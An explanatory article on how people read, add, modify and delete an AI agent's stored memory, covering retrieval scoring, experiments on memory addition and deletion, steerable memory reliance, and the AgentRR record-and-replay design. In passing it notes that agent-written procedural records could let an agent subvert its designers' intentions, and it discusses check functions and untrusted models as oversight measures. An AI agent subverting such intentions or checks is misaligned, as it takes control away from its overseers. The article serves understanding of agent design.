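# Human editing of an AI agent's stored memory

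## What an agent's memory is and how a person can change it

Human editing of an AI agent's stored memory means reading, adding to, changing or deleting the information that the agent keeps from earlier work and consults in later tasks. An agent is a language model, plus the software around it, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. Its memory is stored outside the model, usually as text in a file or database that people can open. A person who corrects an entry may change what the agent does next without retraining the model or repeating the correction every day.

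The idea of an agent is older than language models. The standard AI textbook, quoted in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025), defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for language models in which software turns observations into text, the model reads the text and produces an action, and the result comes back as more text.

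The model itself keeps nothing from this loop. Sumers and colleagues call language models stateless, meaning that no information carries over from one call to the next. Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Any other information the model uses must be in its context, the text it reads when it produces its next output. During a session, the software adds earlier exchanges to the context of each call. A new session starts with a fresh context, so a correction from an earlier session is lost unless something saved it.

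*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) defines memory as information outside the current call that the system can write and later use, and treats the context as the place where the system uses it. The definition also includes weights updated after deployment, but the memory that people edit directly is stored outside the weights. This stored memory resembles the document collections that many chatbots search for facts, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The classical version of that technique searches a fixed library, whereas an agent's memory accumulates from its own work, though Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) concede in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that the boundary has blurred.

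### The memory cycle

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code. It is one of three agents that Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Each record in its memory holds a past question and the code the agent wrote for it.

1. A clinician's question arrives.
2. The software searches the store and retrieves the four records whose questions most resemble the new one.
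3. It copies those records into the context, where they serve as worked examples.
4. The model reads the question and the examples and writes code, which the software runs.
5. The system decides whether to save the new question and code as a further record.

Because of the last step, an error in one answer can turn up as an example in the next. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps. A person who edits the store does so between turns, after the agent has written a record and before it retrieves that record.

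The search in step 2 needs a measure of resemblance. A text encoder, a separate model, converts each question into an embedding: a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. If u is the embedding of the new task and vᵢ the embedding of the task in record i, the score of that record is the cosine of the angle between them:

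score(i) = (u · vᵢ) / (‖u‖ ‖vᵢ‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The software ranks all the records by score and takes the top K, which is 4 for EHRAgent. Other designs use other rules. Sumers and colleagues report that Generative Agents, a simulation of a small town, also scores records by how recent and how important they are.

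This rule ranks records by comparing tasks and ignores the stored actions. Editing a record's actions therefore doesn't change its rank, but rewording its task can.

### Kinds and forms of memory

Designers borrow their terms for types of memory from psychology. Episodic memory holds particular events, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. In DeChant's human examples, remembering a trip to Paris is episodic, knowing that Paris is the capital of France is semantic, and being able to ride a bicycle is procedural. In an agent, an episodic record might be a note that a user corrected the date format on 5 January. After two more such corrections, the agent may write a semantic record, such as Du's example "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". A procedural record might be a stored script for processing a refund.

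The kinds of memory depend on each other, which complicates editing. If a person deletes the semantic record about dates but leaves the three episodes, an agent that derives rules from episodes could write the same rule again. Sumers and colleagues consider writing new procedural records significantly riskier than adding facts or episodes, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

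Storage takes three common forms, and they differ in how well an edit survives.

When memory is stored as *separate records*, as in EHRAgent, a person can change one entry without changing the others. The edit affects the agent only when the agent retrieves that entry in a search.

*A running summary* periodically condenses the agent's history into a shorter text. Each pass drops rare details. Du imagines an agent that has 50 interactions a day and is told on the first day never to call the production database directly. By the third round of summarising, the instruction has disappeared, and the agent then calls the database directly. Later passes can also drop a sentence that a person adds to the summary.

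A *memory file* is a plain text file of facts and rules that both the person and the agent can edit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a file named CLAUDE.md for instructions that the user writes and a separate folder for notes that the model writes about the user's corrections and preferences. The main CLAUDE.md file loads in full at the start of every session, without a similarity search, so any edit to it is in the context of every later session. The file takes up space in the context, and Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably.

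### Four operations, with an example

A person can search or browse a memory store to see what it holds (query), write a new record (add), change the text of an existing record (modify), or remove a record (delete). In 2023, Sumers and colleagues observed that research on language agents had mostly dealt with adding, and that modifying and deleting were understudied.

The following example and its scores are invented. An office agent has three records in memory and retrieves one (K = 1). Its new task is "Order lunch for Friday's team meeting".

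| Record | Past task | Stored actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order lunch for Monday's team meeting | Order twelve ham sandwiches from the café | 0.90 |
| 2 | Order coffee for the board meeting | Order two flasks from the café | 0.72 |
| 3 | Book a room for the team meeting | Reserve Room 4 for an hour | 0.55 |

If nobody intervenes, record 1 enters the context and the agent has twelve ham sandwiches as its model.

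**Query.** The office manager searches the store for "lunch", finds record 1 and notices that it leaves out the team's two vegetarians. Her search doesn't change the store, so record 1 would still enter the context.

She **adds** record 4, with the task "Order lunch for a Friday team meeting" and the actions "Order ten ham sandwiches and two vegetable ones from the café". It scores 0.96, so it takes the single place in the context. But record 1 stays in the store, and the agent will probably retrieve it for the next Monday order and order only ham.

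When the café stops opening on Fridays, she **modifies** record 4 by replacing "café" with "bakery" in its actions. The task text doesn't change, so the score stays at 0.96, and the agent now reads "bakery".

When the bakery closes, she **deletes** record 4. Record 1 returns to the top at 0.90, and the agent again reads the all-ham order from a café that is shut on Fridays. If she deletes record 1 too, the best remaining match is the coffee order at 0.72, which the software retrieves anyway because a plain top-K rule has no minimum score. She would have done better to correct record 1, because deleting a bad record does not add the right information.

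An agent may also fail to follow a memory that reaches its context. Xiong and colleagues found only a tendency, which they call experience-following, for agents to produce output like that in a retrieved record when the tasks are alike. According to the Claude Code documentation, the model treats memory as context, not as enforced configuration, and may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. A user who must prevent an action needs a control outside the model, such as a script that runs whatever the model does.

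### Why not write a prompt, or change the weights?

A prompt, the text a person types for the task at hand, also changes the context, and it works as well as a stored record for a single job. But it lasts one session at most. In Claude Code, an instruction given only in conversation can disappear sooner, when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends copying such instructions into CLAUDE.md.

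A change to the weights lasts longer but is much less precise. Further training on new examples, called fine-tuning, is costly, and Ai judges that retraining for every user, task and correction is rarely feasible. A cheaper approach, knowledge editing, adjusts selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. With either method, a person checking the change has no entry to read. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can delete a fact from a matrix of weights the way they would delete a row from a database. An operator who kept a copy of the old weights can restore it, but this also undoes every later change. Another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), finds that memory in the weights is often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory outside them.

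Experiments support this, at least for facts. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve editing methods with a simple text store, which kept new facts as text and added any that were relevant to a question to the model's prompt. The text store beat the weight-changing methods in every setting, and those methods got sharply worse as edits accumulated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar collapse after applying up to 1,000 edits one at a time. With all methods but one, models answered an average of 9.3 per cent of the edited questions as intended; with the remaining method, they answered 40.5 per cent.

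The damage can also be hard to notice. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) ran five pairings of model and editing method through 1,000 edits. Three fell to the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the usual measure of editing success was still a perfect 1.00. In a gentler run, the test score did not change, but the model's accuracy when answering from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents dropped from 0.592 to 0.471. This matters for agents with a memory store because they also depend on how well the model evaluates retrieved text.

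The comparison is limited because He and colleagues and Anand tested models of seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, on answering questions rather than on long tasks with tools. Editing methods are also improving. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) traces the success of several newer ones to a shared normalisation step, which keeps the weight changes small and reduces how much later edits interfere with earlier ones. Better stability would still not give a user text to read and correct. Hu and colleagues say the advantage of memory held in discrete units outside the weights is that it is typically transparent and easy to edit.

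Users do not always control a memory store, even when they can edit it. Du distinguishes systems that use fixed rules to choose what to keep, systems in which the model chooses by calling memory tools, and systems that train a policy to choose. In many products, the user, the model and the surrounding software all write to the same store. DeChant argues that users should be able to add and delete memories and that agents should not be able to edit them, a division that Claude Code does not follow.

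Assessing any experiment, design or product means establishing what a person could change, who else could change it, and whether the agent behaved differently afterwards. Ai describes a direct test for a change in behaviour, in which an experimenter runs the same model on the same task twice, alters only the contents of the store between runs, and compares what the agent does.

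## An experiment on adding and deleting an agent's records

Xiong and colleagues ran that kind of test. They gave three agents long sequences of tasks, varied only the rules for adding and deleting records, and measured how often each agent succeeded. They used a comparison with the correct answers instead of a human reviewer, so no person took part.

### Three agents and a simulated reviewer

EHRAgent, the health-records agent, retrieves four records per task. AgentDriver plans a car's path a few seconds ahead. It retrieves one record, which holds a past traffic situation and the path planned for it. The third agent, CIC-IoT Agent, retrieves three records and detects intrusions on networks of connected devices. It reads measurements of network traffic, such as packet length and transmission rate, and picks one of 34 labels, most of them types of attack.

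All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The driving test had 2,000 tasks. Judging from the published accuracies and store sizes, the health-record test had about 2,300 questions and the network-traffic test had about 1,200 samples.

The experiment compared four rules for adding records. Under the first, fixed memory, the agent keeps the records it started with (100 for EHRAgent) and adds none. Under the second, it adds a record of every finished task, whether the result was right or wrong.

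The third rule uses a language model as a filter. For driving, the model outputs yes or no on whether a path heads towards the goal, stays in the drivable area and avoids collisions. For network traffic, it classifies the label as correct or incorrect. For health records, the filter is weaker still, because it only checks whether the agent's own model classifies the task as complete.

The fourth rule uses a strict evaluator, software that checks whether the agent's answer contains the correct one or, for driving, whether the planned path's average error over three seconds is below 2.5. Xiong and colleagues describe this as human evaluation, but no human reviewed anything. Real reviewers rarely have an answer key, and they make mistakes, so the strict results approximate the best an accurate reviewer could do by accepting or rejecting records based only on their answers. They don't show what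 a reviewer could achieve by also reading the code, which can be wrong even when its answer is right.

| Rule for adding records | Health records: accuracy (%) | Driving: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 |
| Language-model filter | 31.35 | 37.03 |
| Strict evaluator | 38.86 | 50.94 |

Both agents did worse when they added every new record than when they added none. With the strict evaluator, accuracy on health records more than doubled compared with fixed memory, and success at driving rose by about ten points. The language-model filter helped a great deal on health records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with fixed memory. The network agent was less sensitive to the choice of filter, scoring 60.67 per cent with the language model and 63.33 per cent with the strict evaluator.

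The sizes of the stores help explain these figures. With the language-model filter, EHRAgent ended with 1,881 records, so about 1,780 of its answers had passed. At 31.35 per cent accuracy, only about 735 of all its answers were right, so more than a thousand wrong ones entered the store. In driving, the two filters produced stores of almost equal size, 1,161 and 1,178 records, but success differed by 14 points because of the quality of the records.

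Xiong and colleagues repeated parts of the driving experiment with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and saw the same trend, so the pattern does not seem limited to GPT-4o-mini.

### How a bad record spreads

Experience-following, the tendency to imitate retrieved records, explains why the choice of records matters so much. To measure it, Xiong and colleagues compared two similarities: how closely the new task resembles the retrieved one, and how closely the new output resembles the stored output. For health records, the second figure came from a program that detects plagiarism in code. For driving, it was

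similarity = exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²)

where v₁ and v₂ are two paths written as lists of coordinates. Identical paths score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they diverge. Across the agents, high similarity between tasks tended to go with high similarity between outputs.

As an invented example, suppose EHRAgent's store holds code that counts the patients who received aspirin. When a clinician asks how many received ibuprofen, the agent will tend to write the same code with the drug name changed, which is why a good record is useful.

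It also produces *error propagation*. Suppose the stored code counts prescriptions instead of patients, so that someone with three aspirin prescriptions is counted three times. The agent copies the mistake into its answer about ibuprofen and saves that answer. When it is later asked about paracetamol, it can retrieve two faulty examples.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much incorrect records hurt the driving agent. For each addition rule, they ran a second version that retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. This simulates a reviewer who rewrites every record. The corrected version did better from the start. When the agent added everything or used the language-model filter, it kept falling further behind the corrected version. With the strict evaluator, it caught up and was slightly ahead after roughly 2,000 tasks. Rejecting bad records eventually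 worked as well as correcting every record, although the agent did worse in the meantime. In another test, the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting records and allowed no additions. Performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, so initial errors do harm even when no new records repeat them.

The third effect, *misaligned experience replay*, occurs when a retrieved record looks relevant but gives the agent little to follow. Suppose a stored question asks how many patients were in intensive care last March, and its code reads the figure from a table of monthly totals. The agent retrieves this record for a similarly worded question about last Tuesday, but the table has no daily figures. The agent must work out a new method, and the record has taken up one of four places in the context. The original 2025 paper defines the effect as a mismatch in which the tasks are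 similar but the outputs are not. The version published in July 2026 defines it more broadly, as executions that seem correct but have limited or misleading value as examples. A reviewer who checks only whether the answer was right will approve such a record.

### Deleting records

A record's usefulness becomes clear only when the agent uses it, so Xiong and colleagues also tested rules that delete records later. *Periodic deletion* removes records the agent seldom retrieves. For the health-records agent, the software deleted any record that the agent had not retrieved in 200 tasks. For the other two agents, it kept only records retrieved more than once in 300 tasks.

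*History-based deletion* looks at how well the agent performed when it used a record. Let f be the number of times the software has retrieved the record, and let u₁, u₂, …, u_f be the evaluator's scores for those tasks. The software deletes the record if

f > n and (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

With the strict evaluator on health records, the minimum number of retrievals, n, was 5 and the threshold, β, was 0.7. If the agent retrieved a record for six tasks, the record would be deleted if it got four right, an average of 0.67, but kept if it got five right, an average of 0.83. The minimum prevents a record from being deleted after only one or two unlucky tasks.

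A third rule combines the first two. Under the paper's formula, it would delete only records that fail both tests. But it left far fewer records than either test alone, which suggests that the software removed records that failed either one.

Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed successfully, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Evaluator and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network |
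|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Strict, periodic | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Strict, history-based | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| Strict, combined | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Language model, no deletion | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Language model, periodic | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
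| Language model, history-based | 32.04 (1,818) | 34.02 (1,019) | 53.08 (1,115) |
| Language model, combined | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

Periodic deletion removed most of the store but never lowered accuracy by more than two points, so many of the records were redundant. History-based deletion with the strict evaluator gave the best accuracy in driving and network detection, and came within a quarter of a point of the best on health records. These gains came even though a filter had already kept out wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues attribute them to the removal of misaligned records. In the health-records test, the deleted records had matched new tasks about as well as the surviving ones, but had led to much less similar output.

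The same rule hurt performance when the language model supplied the scores. The network agent lost more than seven points because the rule also deletes good records when the scores are inaccurate. A person who deletes records based on mistaken impressions could presumably also remove good ones.

Deletion also remained effective under two harder conditions. In the first, the researchers sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and presented one group at a time, so the kind of task changed abruptly. Performance stayed close to its level with the original order, though on health records the combined rule did better than history-based deletion alone. In the second, they capped EHRAgent's memory at 100 records, its initial size, and an agent that kept replacing the weakest records still did better than one with fixed memory.

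Xiong and colleagues call the evaluations of later tasks free quality labels for the records behind them. These labels require no extra work only where something already checks the agent's results. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that a deployed agent has no correct answers to compare with, so the score attached to a memory is at best a language model's assessment. A person who checks results could provide better scores without reading the stored records.

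Later designs develop the same idea. *MemRL* (2026) gives each record a learned utility score, updates it as the agent works, and found that the score correlated strongly with task success. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of history-based deletion, which judges each record separately. If the faulty aspirin record has already led to a faulty ibuprofen record, deleting the first leaves the second in place. MemQ stores which records the agent had retrieved when it created each new one, and passes credit for later results back along that chain. A person who finds one bad record could use the same information to find others based on it.

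### A benchmark where memory hardly helped

A more recent test found almost no benefit from stored experience. It was part of *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, November 2026), a wider evaluation of memory systems. The test ran five of these systems and an agent without memory on three streams of tasks from *Evo-Memory* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent can reuse what it learned from earlier tasks. The streams contain 30 problems from a mathematics competition, 198 difficult science questions and 600 tasks that require a correct function call. After each task, the agent received the correct answer. Its conversation then restarted, but its memory persisted until the end of the stream.

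The agent without memory got 80.43 per cent of the 828 tasks right. The best memory system, which stores entries word for word and returns the most recent ones, scored 81.76 per cent, or 11 more tasks. The worst scored 79.95 per cent, below the agent with no memory. Each system had only one run, and the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the differences could be due to chance. Memory helped this agent more on benchmarks that tested recall of facts from earlier conversations, where every system beat the no-memory agent by at least 14 points.

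The two results do not directly contradict each other. Xiong and colleagues compared growing stores with a fixed one and did not test an agent without records, so their gains show the value of choosing records well rather than the value of having records at all. The difference between a rise of 22 points in one study and about one point in the other still needs explaining. Neither paper tests an explanation, so the following possibilities are conjecture.

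*Model strength.* Goel and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a far newer model than GPT-4o-mini. Without memory, it got 90.83 per cent of the function calls right, which left little room for improvement on the largest stream. A strong model may already know most of what a worked example would teach it. But there was also no consistent gain in mathematics and science, where the model scored 30.00 and 56.57 per cent and had ample room to improve.

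Questions about health records repeatedly need the same kinds of database query, so code that worked once is likely to work again with small changes, but competition problems are written to differ from one another. The HEAMS version of the benchmark also consists of single questions and answers, with no live tools, whereas EHRAgent runs the code it writes.

Both studies supplied correct answers, so the quality of the feedback seems an unlikely cause. Its content may matter more, because EHRAgent's records contain whole working programs, while the feedback in HEAMS was only the correct answer. Knowing that the last problem's answer was 204 doesn't help with the next problem.

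*Retrieval.* In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the software puts records in the context for every task. In HEAMS, the agent had memory tools on this benchmark and could choose whether to call them. It apparently seldom called them. The agent without memory used 1,229 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per step, and those with memory used between 1,228 and 1,305. Retrieved records would have added more tokens than that. If this reading is right, the result partly reflects how seldom the agent consulted its memory, which better records could not have changed.

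### Setting how closely the agent follows its memory

Experience-following is unhelpful when the user wants something new. A researcher may want an agent to remember every decision in a project when it drafts the next report, but ignore those decisions when it reviews the method. Deleting the records would make the report worse. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SteeM (Steerable Memory Agent), which keeps the records unchanged and lets the user ask the agent to rely on them more or less.

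The researchers first needed to measure how much an answer relies on the agent's memory. They used a language model as a judge, which reads the request, the memory and the answer, and gives a score from 1 to 5. At 1, the answer rests on general knowledge and uses the project's history only as a loose cue to the topic. At 3, the history shapes what the answer includes and prioritizes. At 5, the answer continues the project's own notes and makes little sense without them. One of the judge's tests is whether the main claims would still have support if the memory were removed. The judge considers content and the pattern of reasoning first, and style can shift the score by one level at most.

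To check the measure, ten volunteers compared 1,000 pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that relied more on memory. Tian and colleagues report that the volunteers' choices agreed strongly with the scores, especially when the two answers' scores were far apart.

If D is the score of an answer and p is the level the user wants, the alignment error is

error = |D − p|

An answer at level 5 for a user who wanted level 2 has an error of 3.

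Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, generated synthetic histories of 400 long projects, half in research and half in tutoring, and the researchers derived more than 10,000 requests from them. Each request came with a user profile and summaries of earlier and current sessions. Most answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small open models from the Qwen3 family scored 4 or 5. Telling the models to rely only slightly on memory made little difference. Tian and colleagues call this *memory anchoring*.

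Training examples of low reliance are hard to collect because models rarely produce them on request. The researchers therefore let models answer first, scored each answer, and had Gemini rewrite the request to imply the level of reliance the answer showed. An answer at level 2 became a correct example for a user who wanted level 2. After discarding weak answers, they fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on 7,000 such examples. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 more requests. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average on a reward combining low alignment error, success at the task and general quality.

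| Average alignment error (lower is better) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Untrained model, given the scoring criteria for the desired level | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| SteeM, fine-tuning only | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| SteeM, with reinforcement learning | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Both trained models had lower average errors than GPT-5 (1.40) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.44). Control is still coarse, because their answers miss the desired level by more than one step on average. If the test requests were spread evenly over the five levels, as the requests for reinforcement learning were, a model that always answered at level 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Unlike such a model, SteeM moved its answers towards the requested level at each setting, while the untrained model's answers stayed at levels 4 and 5 whatever the request.

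In one example, a user asked for new ideas to improve a training method and told the agent to ignore the existing framework. The method stored in the agent's memory sorted documents into ten groups by difficulty and added a harder group after every tenth of the training. The untrained model proposed the same ten groups and schedule, with minor additions. SteeM proposed sampling from all levels of difficulty in changing proportions, and moving on when the model's progress justified it.

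The researchers also trained a version that used five labels, from minimal to maximal reliance, instead of ordinary-language requests. It matched the desired level slightly better, with an error of 1.12 on the larger model. However, it scored lower on a general test of answer quality, at 10.14 compared with 10.43 for SteeM and 10.49 for the untrained model.

SteeM requires changing the model's weights, unlike editing the store, so a user can't add it to a product whose provider keeps the weights private. Masking, which hides some records from the agent for one task, is the alternative closest to editing. Tian and colleagues found that SteeM won more often than masking in direct comparisons. They argue that masking can remove a fact or constraint the task needs, and that the agent can still follow the remaining records as closely as before. One language model chose which records to hide and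 another judged the comparisons, so they didn't test how well a person would choose.

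## Storing a person's demonstration in memory: the AgentRR design

The agents that Xiong and colleagues tested wrote most of their own records. A person can also supply a record by doing the task once while software logs it. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for this called AgentRR, short for Agent Record and Replay.

Some existing tools, such as Chrome Recorder, save a user's clicks and typing on a website and repeat them. This is quick and predictable, but it fails when the page or the task changes. An agent driven by a language model can adapt, but it is slower and can make a different mistake on each run. AgentRR is meant to combine the two approaches by having the agent adapt a recorded procedure within limits taken from successful runs.

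### Record, summarise, replay

While the person works, the software saves two things at every step. One is the state, meaning the relevant features of the screen, such as which page is open and what a field contains. The other is the action, such as a click, some typed text or a call to another program. With S for a state and A for an action, a finished demonstration is a path:

S₀ –A₁→ S₁ –A₂→ S₂ … –Aₙ→ Sₙ

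If the software saved every detail of every screen, later screens would rarely match the saved ones. Feng and colleagues therefore advise recording full details of the elements the person used and only a rough description of the rest of the page.

In the summary stage, the software replays each recording to check whether it still works, and a language model turns the valid recordings into a stored record called an *experience*. An experience has several levels of detail. The low-level version is a script of exact operations, with variables in place of the values that change from task to task. The high-level version is a plan in words that does not depend on a page's layout. Recording the same task twice helps because the differences between two successful runs show which details can vary.

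At replay, the agent prefers the low-level version if the application looks as it did during recording, since running a script takes little reasoning. If the script fails, the agent follows the plan and works out the individual actions, which requires a more capable model. *Check functions*, which the user or a model writes during the summary, test the agent's actions and block those that break a stated condition.

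The demonstration is stored in two versions, a plan and a script. If a person corrects only the plan, the script keeps the old steps, and the agent will follow them whenever it recognizes the page.

### An expense claim on a changed form

In this invented example, an employee records herself in March as she claims a train fare of £48.60. She enters the date and the amount, chooses "Travel" as the category, attaches the receipt and clicks a button at the bottom right to submit the claim. Her demonstration could be stored in three ways.

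| Stored form | Content |
|---|---|
| Literal trace | Type "3 March" in the first box and "48.60" in the second, choose "Travel", attach train.pdf, click at the bottom right |
| Low-level experience | Fill in *date* and *amount*, choose *category*, attach *receipt*, click "Submit" |
| High-level experience | Copy the details from the receipt, choose a suitable category, attach the receipt, ask the user to confirm, submit |

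In May she asks the agent to claim £62 for dinner with a client. The finance department has since added a currency box above the amount and put a "Save draft" button where "Submit" used to be. An agent that repeated the literal trace would type the price of a train ticket into the currency box, attach the wrong receipt and save a draft.

The low-level script has the right values because the employee supplies new ones. But it finds each box through the page's code, so if the redesign changed that code, the script stops at the first box it cannot find.

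The agent then turns to the high-level plan and finds the boxes by their labels. This works until it has to choose a category. The form offers both "Meals" and "Client entertainment". Company policy requires "Client entertainment" for this dinner, along with the guests' names. The employee knows the policy, but she demonstrated the task with a train fare, so she had no reason to show it. The agent picks "Meals", and the form accepts the claim.

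She could fix this by recording a second claim, for a meal with a client, but it would be quicker to add instructions to the plan on when to use each category and when to list guests. The edited plan is more specific than "choose a suitable category" but, unlike the trace, still works when a button moves.

### What check functions can guarantee

Feng and colleagues list four things that a check function typically verifies. For the expense claim, they might be:

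- *The flow of the task:* the agent may not submit a claim before the user confirms it.
- *Preconditions:* a receipt must be attached before the agent can submit.
- *Values:* the amount on the form must equal the amount in the user's request.
- *Safety rules that hold throughout,* including limits on repetition: five receipts should produce five claims.

A check function can be ordinary code, or a description in words that a second model applies. Feng and colleagues treat these functions as a *trusted computing base*, the small part of a system that its safety depends on. They want the functions to be much smaller than the agent's model so that people can audit them. They write that once the user has audited them, the agent is guaranteed to meet the user's safety requirements throughout the replay.

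That promise is too strong. Code can reliably block a submission without a receipt if the agent has no other way to submit and the code reads the page correctly. But one reading method the researchers suggest, text recognition on a screenshot, can misread a figure. When a model applies a check, it can make the same mistakes as the agent. Even perfect checks cover only the conditions somebody wrote down, so the dinner filed under "Meals" passes all four of those above.

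Check functions can also block harmless actions. In the paper's example, the agent tries to fill in a "date" field after a "gate" field. The form allows this, but the check function rejects it because no recorded run used that order. The rule prevents errors on forms where the order matters, but on other forms it stops the agent until someone records another run or relaxes the rule.

### What the researchers built

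Feng and colleagues restrict their prototype to repetitive tasks with clear boundaries, such as web forms, hotel bookings and online purchases. They demonstrate it on one online form with two recorded runs, one that fills in the fields from top to bottom and one that doesn't. They report that OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on this form without finishing it, but they give no time or success rate for AgentRR. In a table comparing it with other approaches, they rate its speed, accuracy and ability to generalise as "High", without figures. The paper is therefore evidence that the design can be built, but it doesn't establish how well the design works.

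Several other parts of the design are proposals. In one, a large model works out how to do a task and a small model on a phone replays the steps. In another, an untrusted model explores a task in an isolated environment, and a trusted one then repeats only the approved actions. The researchers also propose an *Experience Store* where users upload, download and rate one another's recordings. They acknowledge that summaries can be incomplete, that generated scripts can fail, and that fully reliable recording is hard to achieve on web pages whose elements change as they load.

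### How much of a past run the agent should see

A later experiment in *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off that AgentRR's levels are meant to manage. It used an agent's runs instead of human demonstrations, but both present the same difficulty because each mixes a useful procedure with names, dates and files that no longer apply.

The tasks came from three simulated environments: WebArena (websites), WorkArena (office work in a browser) and AppWorld (everyday apps operated through code). An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved a set of tasks, and the researchers stored 623 runs that passed the environments' automatic checks. They then wrote up to four new versions of each task, for a total of 2,391 test tasks. Some versions kept the original request, while others kept the procedure but changed one or more values.

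For each task, software retrieved five stored runs and a model picked one. The agent then received that run in full, a general summary written before the new task was known, or a note written for the new task. In a fourth condition it had no memory. The researchers call the note *query-conditioned reuse*. To write it, a model reads the old run, the new request and the first screen, and lists:

1. the part of the procedure that still applies
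2. the values the agent must look up again
3. the conditions under which it should ignore the old run
4. a check to make before finishing.

| What the agent received | Success (%) | Calls to tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 38.4 | 24.6 | 15,200 |
| General summary | 47.9 | 20.8 | 8,100 |
| Full run | 51.6 | 21.9 | 18,400 |
| Note for the new task | 62.3 | 16.7 | 9,400 |

The success rates are averages over the three environments, and the other two columns are averages per task. Using the note took 48.9 per cent fewer tokens than the full run, even counting the tokens spent writing it.

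The gap between the full run and the note depended on how much had changed. When the new task was the same as the old one, the full run raised success by 26.9 points over no memory, and the note raised it by 29.6. When at least four values had changed, or both the main subject of the task and the starting state, the full run added only 2.2 points, while the note added 20.1. In that group, agents with the full run reused an outdated value in 46.9 per cent of tasks, as one would expect from experience-following, compared with 10.9 per cent for agents with the note. When the full run was longer than 35 actions, it added only 2.9 points, compared with 13.2 for the note.

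For AgentRR, these results support replaying exact steps only when almost nothing has changed. They also point to a weakness in its high-level plans, which, like the general summary, are written by a model before it knows the next task. It may be better to store the whole demonstration, so that a person can inspect and correct it, and write the short version when the agent needs it. The drawback is that the agent would then act on a short version that nobody has reviewed.

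The test conditions favoured memory. Because the researchers built every new task from a stored run, a usable run was among the five retrieved for 97.8 per cent of tasks. In an ordinary office, many tasks would have no close match. When the software chose one of the five retrieved runs at random, the success rate with the note fell to 44.8 per cent. The experiment did not measure irreversible side effects, such as paying a claim twice.

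### Correcting a demonstration before storing it

People make mistakes when they demonstrate a task. In one recording from a collection of simulated household tasks, a participant picks up a knife, looks up and down, and puts it back for no reason. *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* (Sarch, Jang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICAL (In-Context Abstraction Learning), a method that cleans up such recordings before an agent uses them.

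First, a model that reads text and images removes wasted steps and adds comments on subgoals, causes and effects. The agent then tries the revised steps. If an action fails, an observer explains the problem in ordinary language, the model revises the steps and comments, and the agent tries again. The system stores the result only if the agent succeeds.

In one test on a shopping site, the agent was asked for the most recently posted blue iPhone and was about to type "blue iPhone" into the search box. The observer wrote that opening the site's phone category first would probably work better. The model changed the next action to a click on that category and added a general comment, applicable to other searches, that choosing a category before searching is more effective.

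Sarch and colleagues compared several kinds of stored examples on household tasks the agent had not seen. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

| Stored examples | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8 |
| Human demonstrations, actions inferred from video | 17.2 |
| Human demonstrations, true actions | 26.5 |
| Examples written by experts | 34.5 |
| ICAL | 35.1 |
| ICAL without the feedback stage | 29.9 |

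Corrected demonstrations clearly did better than raw ones, and about as well as the 19 examples that experts had written by hand. In this test, the simulator detected each failed action, and software rather than a person described the failure in a sentence, for instance that the toaster was full. The 5.2 points lost without the feedback stage therefore show the value of accurate feedback, whether or not a person provides it.

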